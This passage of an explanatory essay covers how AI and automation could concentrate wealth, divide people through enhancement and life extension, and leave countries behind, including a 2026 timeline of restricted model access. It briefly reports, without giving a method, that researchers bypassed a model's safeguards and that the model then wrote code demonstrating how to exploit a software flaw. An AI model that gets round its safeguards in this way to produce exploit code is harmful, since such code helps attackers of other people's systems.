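The person staking half loses almost everything even though the odds are in their favour. Each loss halves their wealth, which must then double to recover, but a win adds only 50%. Yet in a very large group of people who each stake half, average wealth after 100 bets is about $1.4 million, because a few extraordinarily lucky members hold almost all the money.

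Trammell and Patel use a mathematical result about investing over very long periods. If everyone saves at the same rate and can make the same investments, people who approximately follow the Kelly rule will almost certainly end up owning nearly everything. More cautious investors grow their wealth more slowly, and reckless ones go broke. How much risk someone should take still depends on their preferences, so a person who would hate to lose a fifth of their wealth has good reason to stake less than the rule prescribes.

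People who stay close to the Kelly rule fall behind slowly. In the table, someone who stakes 10% each time still has 60% as much as the Kelly investor after 100 bets. If those bets came once a year, this gap would matter much less over a century than spending a fifth of one's income.

Trammell and Patel conclude that people who aren't rich but want a large share of the future should take far more risk than usual. They will probably go bust, but they have no other chance of catching up. The newsletter Moontower describes an investor who raised $225 million and used borrowed money to bet on chip and data-centre companies. The fund held over $25 billion at its peak. In late July 2026 it lost two-thirds of its assets within a week. One bad week doesn't prove that the investor had exceeded the Kelly fraction, but borrowing makes it easy to do so.

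### How concentrated ownership could become

If fortunes grow faster than the economy, wealth will concentrate unless enough of them disappear. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) linked this process to automation, which raises the return on wealth in their model. They measure the result with a "return gap", a more general version of Piketty's gap between the return on capital and the growth rate. When the return gap widens, the largest fortunes pull further ahead of the rest.

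Small changes in how fast fortunes grow can greatly change how concentrated wealth becomes. In a simplified example, everyone starts with the same wealth and every fortune outgrows the economy by 2% a year. Each year 2.8% of owners lose everything, through bankruptcy or careless heirs, and newcomers replace them at the bottom. Hanson's tail exponent is then the rate of loss divided by the extra growth, or 2.8/2 = 1.4, and the richest 1% own about 27% of all wealth. If automation raises the extra growth to 2.4%, the exponent falls to about 1.17 and the share of the richest 1% rises to about 52%. At 2.8% the exponent reaches 1, and wealth keeps concentrating without reaching a stable distribution.

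*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) uses a computer model to follow 2,000 people over 600 periods. Machines' share of tasks rises from half to about 95%. Some people earn persistently higher returns than others, and someone with a five-point advantage still has about half of it after eight years. In each period, 2% of people die, and newcomers with little wealth replace them.

How much returns differ between people turned out to matter most for inequality. Wossnig measured the spread by its standard deviation, a typical distance from the average return:

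| Spread of returns | Gini coefficient for wealth | Share of richest 1% | Share of richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.44 | 12% | 35% |
| 5 points | 0.63 | 24% | 53% |
| 7 points | 0.75 | 39% | 68% |

The middle row uses a spread measured in real households, though it gives the top 1% a smaller share than they already have in the United States. Inequality eventually stops rising in every row, but the simulation keeps two important limits on inequality that Trammell and Patel expect to disappear. Wossnig assumes that capital and labour are complements, with an elasticity of 0.6, so workers keep earning wages and buying shares. And when simulated people die, people with little wealth replace them. Trammell and Patel expect that full automation will end wages and that trusts will preserve the fortunes of the dead.

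Wossnig also modeled companies that charge much more for AI than it costs to run. When residents own those companies, the wealth Gini is about 0.60, compared with 0.54 when foreigners own them and the profits leave the country. The richest 1% hold about 17% in both cases. The gains are spread among shareholders because the model divides AI profits in proportion to their shareholdings. If the most profitable companies stayed private, more of the gains would go to the very richest.

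Concentrated ownership might make the whole economy smaller. Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, compares two hypothetical economies. In one, automation badly hurts less skilled workers, makes old equipment obsolete and sends its profits to few households, and capital and consumption end up lower than they would have been without automation. In the other, ownership is broader and automation more productive, and both end up higher. Because the economies differ in several ways, the comparison can't show how much ownership contributes to the result. Bayraktar places the present American economy near the boundary between the two.

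### What could break up large fortunes

New companies have done a lot to keep old money from dominating. When a startup succeeds, its founders and early employees become rich, and it takes customers from established firms, whose owners often have older fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect this to end once AI systems do the work of entrepreneurs. The owner of such a system would receive the wealth that now goes to a founder, and could leave the system to a child.

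Until full automation arrives, AI may produce more new fortunes than usual. A founder who started with little could become richer than a family that has been rich for a century, so the richest people at that point may not be the richest people today. This helps ambitious engineers but not the quarter of Americans who own nothing.

Even old fortunes that are invested sensibly could fall behind. A reader who replied to Trammell and Patel's essay argued that fast technological change creates new kinds of capital before ordinary funds can include them, so those with the best information buy first. The reader expected AI systems to have that information, in which case all human owners would fall behind. That could happen only if the law let AI systems own property or humans lost control of them.

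Heirs may also spend more than Trammell and Patel expect. In the simplified example, suppose automation raises the extra growth of fortunes from 2% to 2.4% a year. If 3.4% of owners lost everything each year instead of 2.8%, the richest 1% would own only about 26% of the wealth. But the fortunes whose owners resist spending would keep growing and eventually make up most of the wealth. Taxes could slow the growth of all fortunes, including the carefully managed ones.

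### Whether the gap matters if everyone is rich

Mowshowitz doesn't think wealth inequality is a problem in itself. He asks why anyone with a comfortable apartment and a million dollars should mind that somebody else owns the Andromeda galaxy, which is hard to enjoy. He would gladly let other people own galaxies in exchange for a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing for himself and his family. He still wants some redistribution, because people without capital or valuable labour would otherwise starve, but he thinks a very small tax would be enough in such a rich world.

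Patel disagrees. According to Mowshowitz, Patel thinks it would be wrong for the heirs of Google co-founder Larry Page to own galaxies through investments made before automation, even if everyone else had $10 million a year. People may agree with him without having worked out a theory of justice. Ben Thompson, in a discussion summarised in TBPN Digest's *AI, inequality, and the 22nd century* (2026), argued that people fixate on having less than others even when they have plenty.

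Mowshowitz cites a review of earlier studies, published in Nature, which concluded that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health. This is evidence against the idea that inequality always makes people miserable. But the studies could only compare existing societies, where the gaps are tiny compared with the gap between owning an apartment and owning a galaxy.

The economist Tom Holden argues that we should care about unequal consumption, not unequal wealth. By that measure the future looks less unequal, because the people who pull furthest ahead spend the smallest fraction of what they own. Someone who reinvests nearly everything might live no better than a neighbour with a thousandth of the wealth. Mowshowitz replies that the distinction between investing and consuming may not hold, since a rich person who "invests" in a project for its own sake is consuming.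 A private space programme, for example, could be both investment and consumption.

Mowshowitz takes the danger of power more seriously. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires just wanted to improve their gadgets, but now says that some of them have tilted elections, paid bribes for pardons or bought news media to promote their views. Graham thinks most still don't. Someone living on $10 million a year would have little protection if the owners of galaxies decided to take that income away. One reader responded to Mowshowitz's enthusiasm for the bargain by joking that his galactic neighbors would soon kill him.

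## Longer life and enhancement for those who can pay

Rich people could also buy extra decades of life, a better memory or improved genes for their children. If these purchases help them earn more, a gap in wealth could become a gap in ability and lifespan, which poor people could not close by saving or studying.

### From *Remaking Eden* to *Homo Deus*

The geneticist Lee Silver imagined where this might lead in his book *Remaking Eden*. An extract in Times Higher Education, *It's not the meek who will inherit* (1998), describes the United States in 2350. A tenth of Americans, the "GenRich", carry laboratory-made genes. They control the economy and the media, while the "Naturals" do low-paid service work and manual labour. Some Natural families bought their way up in the early centuries, but GenRich parents kept adding new genes to the ones their children inherited, until hardly anyone could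 catch up. By 2350 most couples from different classes are infertile, and Silver's imaginary scientists expect two separate species by 3000.

Silver pointed out that people turned wolves into poodles and St Bernards within a hundred generations. But poodles and St Bernards still belong to one species, so the comparison supports his two classes better than his two species. In *Human Genetic Enhancements*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) also doubted that the rich would gain first. He noted that some serious diseases come from a single faulty gene, while talents probably depend on many genes. If the diseases are easier to cure, genetic engineering might first help the people with the worst genetic luck.

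In *Transhumanism*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004) criticised the movement of that name, which wants people to be free to improve their bodies and minds with technology. He argued that equal rights rest on a belief that all humans share an essence that matters more than their differences in looks or intelligence. If some people changed that essence, they might claim more rights than those left behind. In a line from his earlier book, quoted in PopMatters' *Our Post-Human Future*, he imagined breeding some people "with saddles on their backs, and others with boots and spurs".

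In *Transhumanism*, Bostrom (2004) replied that democracies already give equal rights to people with very unequal abilities. If a visitor from outer space could think and act morally as we do, we wouldn't deny her rights because she lacked a human essence. This is a good answer about how enhanced people should treat everyone else, but it doesn't show that they would treat them that way.

Blake (2025), in *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, makes an argument similar to Fukuyama's without relying on a human essence. He thinks citizens take one another seriously partly because their lives follow a similar course. If the rich lived to 160 and the poor to 80, turning 50 would mean something different to each. Blake cites evidence that the wealthy already tend to explain poverty by the failings of poor people, and he expects a large gap in lifespans to make this worse. He doesn't consider this argument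 a decisive reason to reject life extension.

In *We can witness the most unequal societies in history*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who wrote *Homo Deus* (2016), argues that aristocrats always wrongly believed they were more talented than peasants, but that enhancement could make the rich more talented than the poor by 2100. He also considers how AI could make most people's work unnecessary, which would give governments less reason to pay for their health and education. The poor could then lose the public services most likely to provide them with the same enhancements.

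A reviewer of *Homo Deus* in Times Higher Education thought Harari was describing a larger version of an old inequality. The reviewer's example was HIV, which Western medicine had largely controlled while it remained "a death sentence" in Africa.

### How one purchase pays for the next

Suppose a treatment that improves concentration costs $200,000 and raises a person's earnings by 10%. A surgeon who earns $500,000 gains $50,000 a year, so she recovers the cost in four years. A cleaner who earns $50,000 gains $5,000 a year and would need 40 years, so a bank is unlikely to lend him the money.

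The surgeon can then buy another improvement. If each one costs the same, raises her earnings by another 10% and pays for itself before she buys the next, she will have paid off ten after about 27 years. She will then earn 26 times as much as the cleaner, up from ten times. Bess argues that hard work could not make up for such a difference, because the advantage would lie in the body and brain that do the work.

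The gap stops growing if the improvements run out or become cheap. If an improvement cost $20,000, the cleaner would also recover the cost in four years. The gap also stops growing if human ability no longer earns much. Under full automation, an excellent memory might be worth little in the labour market, and Silver's GenRich scientists would have to compete with machines. A child whose parents choose her genes in 2026 will not start work until the late 2040s, and AI may automate that work before then. Longer life would remain valuable to owners, who could keep reinvesting for the extra decades, though a family trust can also keep reinvesting after an owner dies.

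### Health, height and the enhancement race

Some improvements, such as better health, are worth having even if everyone else has them. Better health also helps other people, because those who catch fewer infections pass on fewer. Other improvements are positional goods, which are valuable only to people who have more of them than others do. Bostrom uses height as an example. Tall men tend to earn more, so parents might pay to make a son two inches taller, but if all parents did this, they would all have paid for nothing. He would subsidise enhancements that help other people as well as the buyer, and perhaps tax spending on positional ones.

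Fukuyama asked whether anyone could forgo enhancement once some people had moved ahead. Bognar (2012) examined this question in *Enhancement and Equality* with a game between two couples. If neither couple pays for a taller child, each scores 1. If only one pays, that couple scores 2 and the other scores −1. If both pay, each scores 0. Each couple scores higher by paying, whatever the other does, so both pay and end up worse off than they would be under a ban.

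Bognar's other game applies to enhancements that harm society more as they spread, for example by weakening solidarity. If only one person is enhanced, that person scores 1 and the other scores 0. If neither is enhanced, each scores ½. If both are, each scores ½(1 − c), where c measures the harm to society. When c is 2, two enhanced people score −½ each, so a person who expects the other to choose enhancement does better to decline it. In a large population, the share who choose enhancement is 1/c, which is half when c is 2 and a quarter when c is 4. Bognar expects the better-off to choose it, since they can protect themselves from the harm. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the game, and nobody knows what c would be for a real treatment.

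Most goods are partly positional. Cleverer people enjoy being clever and may invent things that help everyone, but they also take jobs that others wanted. Bognar adds that even health affects competition, because ill people miss opportunities that healthy people can take.

Early buyers could fall behind too. Sparrow (2015), in *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, points out that parents can change an embryo only once. If the technology improves as quickly as consumer electronics, a child given the best genes available might be out of date by her early twenties. This would weaken any one enhanced person's position, but a rich family could stay ahead by buying the latest version for each new child.

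### Kurzweil's mobile phones

The futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks the rich would be ahead only briefly. In *Potential for the elite to dominate the singularity* (Ting and Kurzweil, 2014), a published exchange of letters with the health researcher Joseph Ting, he put the rate at which information technology gets cheaper at about 50%. He wrote that only wealthy people could afford mobile phones 15 years earlier, and that there were now about six billion phones in the world. He argued that new technology is expensive while it works badly and almost free by the time it works well. He used the phone example again in a later interview, quoted in PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll 'expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045'*, and said that "this issue goes away over time".

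If Kurzweil means 50% a year, a treatment that costs $1 million today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. But this applies only to the part of the price that falls as fast as the price of computing. If half of the million pays for surgeons, nurses and an operating theatre, and those costs don't fall, the treatment will still cost just over $500,000. Sparrow notes that cancer survival, the discovery of antibiotics and fusion power have not improved exponentially as computer chips have. Robots might eventually make surgery cheap, and treatments that come as pills don't require a surgeon. Land and energy could become more expensive, as Barnett expects, but most medical treatments use little of either.

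Kurzweil's argument would apply best to uploading as a way to escape death, because the main running cost is computing. One mind might need $200 million worth of chips today, but those chips would cost about $200,000 if their price halved every year for ten years. However, computing doesn't always get cheaper, and the cost of renting H100 chips rose in 2026.

Uploads would still be unequal if uploading were cheap. The blog post *#Occupy the #Singularity* argues that rich uploads could buy more hardware and think faster. If running at human speed cost $10,000 a year, someone with $1 million a year to spend could do a century of thinking in that year. The post compares this to the online game World of Warcraft, where no character needs food or housing, but players with more free time get the best equipment and stay ahead. The advantage may be limited, because someone who runs many copies of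 themselves has to keep reconciling what the copies have learned.

The futurist Zoltan Istvan fears that the first person or group to merge with a superintelligent machine would stop others from doing the same, to protect their power. He assumes they would want to stop others, but he also accepts that several groups might merge with one separately.

Ting replied that a cheap phone in sub-Saharan Africa was still much worse than the latest iPhone, and he expected the same gap in quality to persist for enhancements. Sparrow likewise observes that old features get cheaper while the newest device costs about as much as ever.

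Whether a short lead lasts depends on how often new treatments appear. If a new one comes out every five years, adds two years of life and takes 15 years to reach the poor, the poor are always three treatments, or six years of life, behind. If a new one comes out every year and takes just as long to spread, they are 15 treatments, or 30 years of life, behind. Bognar therefore argues that technology can narrow the gap only if it spreads faster than new technology arrives, and he doubts that it will.

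Waiting for life-extending treatment would do much more harm than waiting for a mobile phone did, because some people would die before they could afford it. Kurzweil expects "longevity escape velocity" in the early 2030s, when medical progress would add a year to people's remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. If he is right, a rich 80-year-old might live for centuries, while a poor one might die at 85 waiting for the price to fall.

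### How quickly expensive treatments have spread

European royalty were early buyers of longer life. In the eighteenth century, only the richest could afford oranges against scurvy, cinchona bark against malaria and inoculation against smallpox. By the early 1800s, members of the English royal family lived 12.5 years longer on average than the general population, according to Bognar. The benefits took almost two centuries to become noticeable for everyone else, and by then the rich were living even longer. But the extra years didn't keep the monarchy in power, since Parliament took over most of its remaining authority in the nineteenth century.

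The price of HIV drugs fell much faster than Kurzweil's 50% a year. A year's treatment cost $10,000 to $15,000 in 2000 and $140 in 2005, according to *A Dollar A Day*. At Kurzweil's rate, it would have cost about $400 in 2005. But UNAIDS's *Big drops in the cost of antiretroviral medicines* (2021) credits activists and competition between generic drug makers, so the fall was not an automatic result of better technology.

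The drugs reached people much more slowly than the price fell, as figures from UNAIDS's *Global HIV statistics* (2026) show:

| Year | People living with HIV | People on treatment | Share on treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 32.5 million | 7.6 million | 23% |
| 2015 | 35.9 million | 16.8 million | 47% |
| 2020 | 38.9 million | 26.3 million | 68% |
| 2025 | 41.0 million | 32.1 million | 78% |

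AIDS killed about 2.1 million people in 2004, the worst year, although effective drug combinations had existed for most of a decade. Five years after the price of these drugs had fallen by 99%, more than three-quarters of the people who needed them were still not getting them.

A region's wealth is now a poor predictor of whether its people with HIV get treatment. In eastern and southern Africa, 85% of people with HIV are on treatment, compared with 80% in western and central Europe and North America and 56% in eastern Europe and central Asia. The *Homo Deus* reviewer's example is therefore out of date. Governments and donors can get an expensive treatment to poor people if they decide to pay for it, though international funding for HIV fell by 18% in 2025.

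Patents greatly raise the price of lenacapavir, a newer drug that prevents nearly all HIV infections with two injections a year. De Carvalho (2026), in *High prices and funding cuts stall HIV prevention revolution*, reports that the patented version costs more than $20,000 a year, while generic versions could cost as little as $40. Brazil helped to test the drug and could make it for about $75, but is not on the list of countries allowed to make cheap copies. By the end of March 2026, just over 6,000 people in five African countries were receiving lenacapavir, according to Positively Positive (2026), while 20 million people worldwide need preventive drugs of some kind. International funders plan to reach 3 million people by 2028, according to UNAIDS (2026).

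### Withholding what not everyone can have

The philosopher John K. Davis argues that life extension shouldn't be banned just because some people can't afford it. Writing in the World Economic Forum's *The ethical implications of living longer* (2018), he agrees that it would be very unjust for the rich to live centuries longer than everyone else. But a ban would take years from some people without giving any to others, which philosophers call "levelling down". Nobody proposes to ban organ transplants, even though there are too few organs for everyone who needs one. A ban might also keep the treatment expensive for longer. Davis thinks society should instead subsidise access as far as it can afford to.

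Davis accepts that people without access lose something, because dying at 80 seems worse if you had a chance of living much longer. He suggests multiplying the extra years by the chance of getting them, so a 20% chance of another 100 years makes a death worse by 20 years. His earlier article, *Collective suttee* (2004), concluded that such burdens are probably too small to justify denying decades or centuries of life to those who can pay.

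This argument is strongest for treatments that only improve health. Banning an enhancement whose only benefit is an advantage over other people is not levelling down, because those who couldn't have bought it would gain from the ban. Life extension falls between the two. A transplant patient usually hopes to return to normal health, but someone with 80 extra years of experience and savings would be a strong competitor for jobs and houses.

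The philosopher Nicholas Agar doubts that Davis's subsidy would reach many people. In a review of Davis's book, *New Methuselahs*, he argues that if the first treatments are very expensive, a modest tax on the billionaires who buy them won't pay for everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people each buy a $10 million treatment and pay a 50% tax on it. The tax raises $5 billion, enough to treat only 500 more people. If the price fell to $100, the same money would treat 50 million.

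Agar also thinks billionaires could do more good by spending their money on the needs of the poor. Davis replies that nobody controls all of a society's spending, so life extension needn't wait until all more urgent needs are met. Agar answers that we can still criticise how people spend their money. People are free to invest in life extension, just as they are free to buy a fleet of Porsches, but they could do something morally better with the money.

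A ban would also be hard to enforce. Silver noted that building a nuclear weapon takes billions of dollars and government-controlled materials, while a small business anywhere could run a genetic clinic. If one country banned the treatments, its richest citizens could still travel abroad for them.

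## Countries without the strongest AI models

Countries could also divide into owners and everyone else. Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, and people in rich countries own most of the world's shares, chips and data centres. Many poor countries have grown by supplying large numbers of low-paid workers, whose labour would be worth very little under full automation.

### Why poor countries could stop catching up

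Catch-up growth happens when a poor country grows faster than rich ones by adopting equipment and methods that rich countries already use. The richest countries need new inventions to grow, but a country whose farmers plough by hand can grow by importing tractors. Trammell and Patel write that the poorest countries have, on average, grown faster than the richest for about 75 years. Other economists see a general pattern of catch-up only from the 1990s, because many African and Latin American economies stagnated before then.

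The formula that Barnett used for wages also shows why poor countries gain so much from new equipment. Suppose two countries have the same technology, but each worker in the rich one has 27 times as much equipment. With a capital exponent of 1/3, those workers produce only three times as much (the cube root of 27). One more machine adds nine times as much output in the poor country, so investors have a strong reason to build there. If the poor country then grows by 5% a year and the rich one by 2%, it catches up in about 38 years.

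Under full automation, a machine doesn't need a worker and produces the same amount in either country, so the ninefold advantage disappears. Trammell and Patel conclude that countries' relative incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with. In the example, the income gap would grow from threefold to 27-fold once machines produced nearly everything, matching the gap in equipment per person.

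Owners might still build robot factories in poor countries, since the factories could go anywhere with land and power. But while a foreign-owned shoe factory today pays wages to thousands of local people, a robot factory would pay almost none, and its profits would go abroad. The country's output could rise sharply while its people's incomes barely changed, unless the government managed to tax the owners without driving them away.

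AI could hurt poor countries long before machines can do everything. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, warned that AI could reverse developing countries' gains from half a century of integration into the world economy. They expect AI to reduce the need for labour and raw materials, and to create winner-takes-all markets. A shirt exporter would lose customers if robots elsewhere could sew shirts more cheaply, and a copper exporter would lose sales if better designs used less copper. In a winner-takes-all market, such as internet search, most of the profit goes to one company, usually in a rich country.

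Korinek and Stiglitz wrote before ChatGPT existed. AI has since become much better at office work than at sewing, so Indian software firms may be more at risk for now than Bangladeshi garment factories. AI could also help poorer countries catch up faster while people are still necessary. Imported equipment is of little use without people who know how to run it, and AI can supply some of that knowledge cheaply. Most of the customer-support agents in the study that Leigh described worked in the Philippines. Whether such workers benefit depends on whether their employers win more business or hire fewer of them.

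### Why oil and minerals would not be enough

American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the oil rather than the local workforce, so some resource-rich countries could keep catching up. But natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, so a country that lived entirely on them would need a share of the world's resources 20 times its share of the world's population to reach the average income. That is possible for a small oil state but not for a country as populous as Pakistan.

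Suppose the poorest half of humanity owned every natural resource on Earth and had no other income. They would receive 5% of the world's income and the other half would receive 95%, or 19 times as much per person. In reality, foreigners own many of the natural resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. If the richer half of humanity owned half of all the resources in this example, it would receive 39 times as much per person.

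If land ever became scarce enough to raise the 5%, the owners of robots might already have bought much of it.

### Leicht's "permanent periphery"

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a 2026 essay for the magazine Asterisk, Leicht argues that the San Francisco engineers who fear joining an underclass are among the people with the least reason to worry. If AI makes American companies immensely rich, American voters can have them taxed, restrained or even shut down. Leicht counts 193 countries without a frontier AI developer of their own to tax or regulate.

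Countries without the strongest AI models would still face disruption from AI. Criminals could use it to attack their hospitals and banks, and foreign manufacturers with better AI could undercut their exporters. Their own firms might get the best models late. Leicht gives three reasons for American developers to serve trusted American customers first: rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers (distillation), foreign customers may misuse it, and there may not be enough computing power for everyone.

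Economies on Leicht's periphery would keep growing, and people there would not be poor by today's standards. They could still sell holidays and handmade goods to the leading countries, but these exports would buy a shrinking share of the world's output. The periphery's governments would have little power to resist a stronger country's demands.

Leicht worries most about "middle powers" such as Germany and Japan, which have advanced economies to lose. He expects them to be tempted to shut out American AI and protect local alternatives. South Korea and Taiwan once protected young industries successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world, which made it easier to open up again later. An ageing country that closed its markets while the rest of the world grew faster would find it harder each year to reopen them.

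Leicht recommends that such countries offer sites and electricity for American data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to the models, and that they hold on to products AI companies can't do without, such as the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines. This advice is less useful to poor countries, which he admits have fewer options.

How much a country loses by getting models late depends on how fast the leaders grow. A country that stays two months behind an economy growing by 3% a year is about 0.5% poorer than the leader. If the leader grows by 30% a year, the difference is about 4%. In Hanson's upload economy, which doubles every month, the follower would have a quarter of the leader's income.

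In all three cases, the ratio between the two countries stays the same as long as the delay does. Leicht expects the effects of a permanent two-month delay to compound, but they would do so only if early users took something that latecomers can't get back, such as customers, patents or stolen secrets. That could happen in cybersecurity or financial trading, where a model has to beat an opponent's model. A school that gets a better AI tutor two months late loses much less.

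### How access to Claude Mythos and Fable changed in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but didn't release it to the public. According to *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

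All eleven outside launch partners named on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page are American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Leicht writes that the first list included no foreign firms or governments. However, heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that at least one foreign body, Britain's AI Security Institute, could test the model.

Anthropic then wanted to add about 70 companies. The White House objected, citing security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic denied the shortage in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Most foreign organisations on the new list had therefore waited at least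 eight weeks, and each still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut out all users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

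| Date in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations, mostly American, get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and selected partners get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic turns off both new models for everyone |
| 26 June | The US government lets more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 |
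| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 1 September | The public gets Fable 5.1, and certain American organisations get Mythos 5.1 |
| By 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency gets Mythos 5 |
| November | Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 |

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were sound, the order denied foreigners an entire model because of something they could already do with a Chinese one.

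Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, to Americans as well as everyone else. The legal scholar Christakis therefore argues that Europeans were wrong to call the order a "kill switch" aimed at them, and he is probably right about the motive. But the order explicitly applied to foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell the two groups apart. With reliable identity checks, a future order could leave American users unaffected.

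Americans regained access to Mythos 5 first. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers kept the older Mythos Preview, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, while the US order cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* reports that ENISA later got Mythos 5. This was five months after the first American companies had received a Mythos model, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) shows that some American organisations had already moved on to the next version.

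The published rules have since loosened. Security teams and life scientists can apply for the newest version through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, which lists no country restrictions. Foreign applicants may still wait longer or fail more often.

American agencies may keep their own lead in access to frontier models. Leicht writes that an executive order gives the US government exclusive access to these models for up to 30 days before release. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes the order as a voluntary framework, so companies could apparently decline. But Anthropic has promised the government early access to any model that greatly advances capabilities relevant to national security.

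Some outsiders can still regulate AI companies. In May 2026, Lucilla Sioli, director of the EU's AI Office, told members of the European Parliament that Anthropic would fall under her office's jurisdiction from 2 August if it wanted to operate in the EU, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. ENISA got Mythos 5 about five weeks after that date. The threat of enforcement may have helped, although talks about access had begun months earlier. A company can't easily ignore a market of about 450 million people, but it could leave a small country without losing much.

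These restrictions concerned computer security and, later, biology. Everyone else could use Fable for ordinary work, except during the 19 days in June. The events of 2026 are good evidence that the US government can cut off other countries' access, but much weaker evidence that it has held back their economies. The evidence of economic harm would be stronger if developers began to restrict models because they were good at designing drugs or running factories.

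### Chinese models that anyone can download

A foreign government can't switch off a model that a country runs on its own computers. As of December 2026, the best models with downloadable weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are Chinese and some months behind the strongest models. A country that uses them pays for chips and electricity but doesn't need permission from the US government or AI companies in San Francisco.

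Many businesses find these models good enough even when they could buy better ones. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb and DoorDash, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). If companies in San Francisco can do much of their work without the strongest models, companies in Nairobi probably can too.

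Leicht doubts that this will last. Chinese developers have less computing power than the American leaders, and he thinks they are starting to keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic, however, predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have models as strong as Mythos in computer security within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. If they did catch up, the Americans would lose their head start, but releases without safeguards would also give criminals the same tool. Countries that had not repaired their software would be in the most danger.

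The Chinese government could also restrict exports. In October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and that other open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Foreigners could also keep using restricted models through websites and apps. The draft would still give Beijing more say over the next generation of models. A country that relied on Chinese models to be less exposed to American decisions would therefore be more exposed to Chinese ones.

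### Falling prices and unequal use

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it charged $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, twice the price of its older Opus 4.8, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

Suppose a programming job takes a person one day, and the model has to read five million tokens and write one million to do it. At Fable 5's price, the job costs $100. That is cheaper than hiring a programmer in a country where one costs $500 a day, but not in a country where one costs $60. At half the price, the model would be cheaper in both countries. Price cuts therefore matter most to users in poor countries, though they also make local programmers easier to replace.

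Prices for AI models have been falling. In September, Anthropic made a 75% cut to its charge for text that a model has already processed, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Mythos 5.2 costs a fifth less than Mythos 5 did. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users of its AI products in September 2026. Even if every American were among them, more than two-thirds would live outside the United States. Mobile phones took much longer to reach as many people.

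People in rich countries use AI far more than people in poor ones. The September 2025 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of the population, India's 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. The average working-age Singaporean thus used Claude about 23 times as much as the average working-age Nigerian. Across countries, a 1% higher income per person went with about 0.7% more use per person, so a country ten times as rich used Claude about five times as much per person.

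Data on Claude use probably exaggerate the gap, because programmers use Claude heavily and many people in poor countries choose free or cheaper services. Microsoft, looking at AI tools more broadly, estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used them in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South". Both figures had risen since the first half of the year, but the gap had widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. Microsoft also estimated that Africans used the Chinese model DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, so downloadable and free models seem to reach places where American companies have fewer customers.

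The International Monetary Fund expects AI to affect workers in rich countries first. Its economists estimated in 2024 that AI could change or replace some of the work in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries. Because poor countries have fewer office jobs, AI can replace less of their work but can also do less to raise their productivity. In a 2025 paper, *The Global Impact of AI*, IMF economists estimated that AI could increase growth in low-income countries but add more than twice as much in advanced economies, leaving poor countries further behind.

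## Political power when workers are no longer needed

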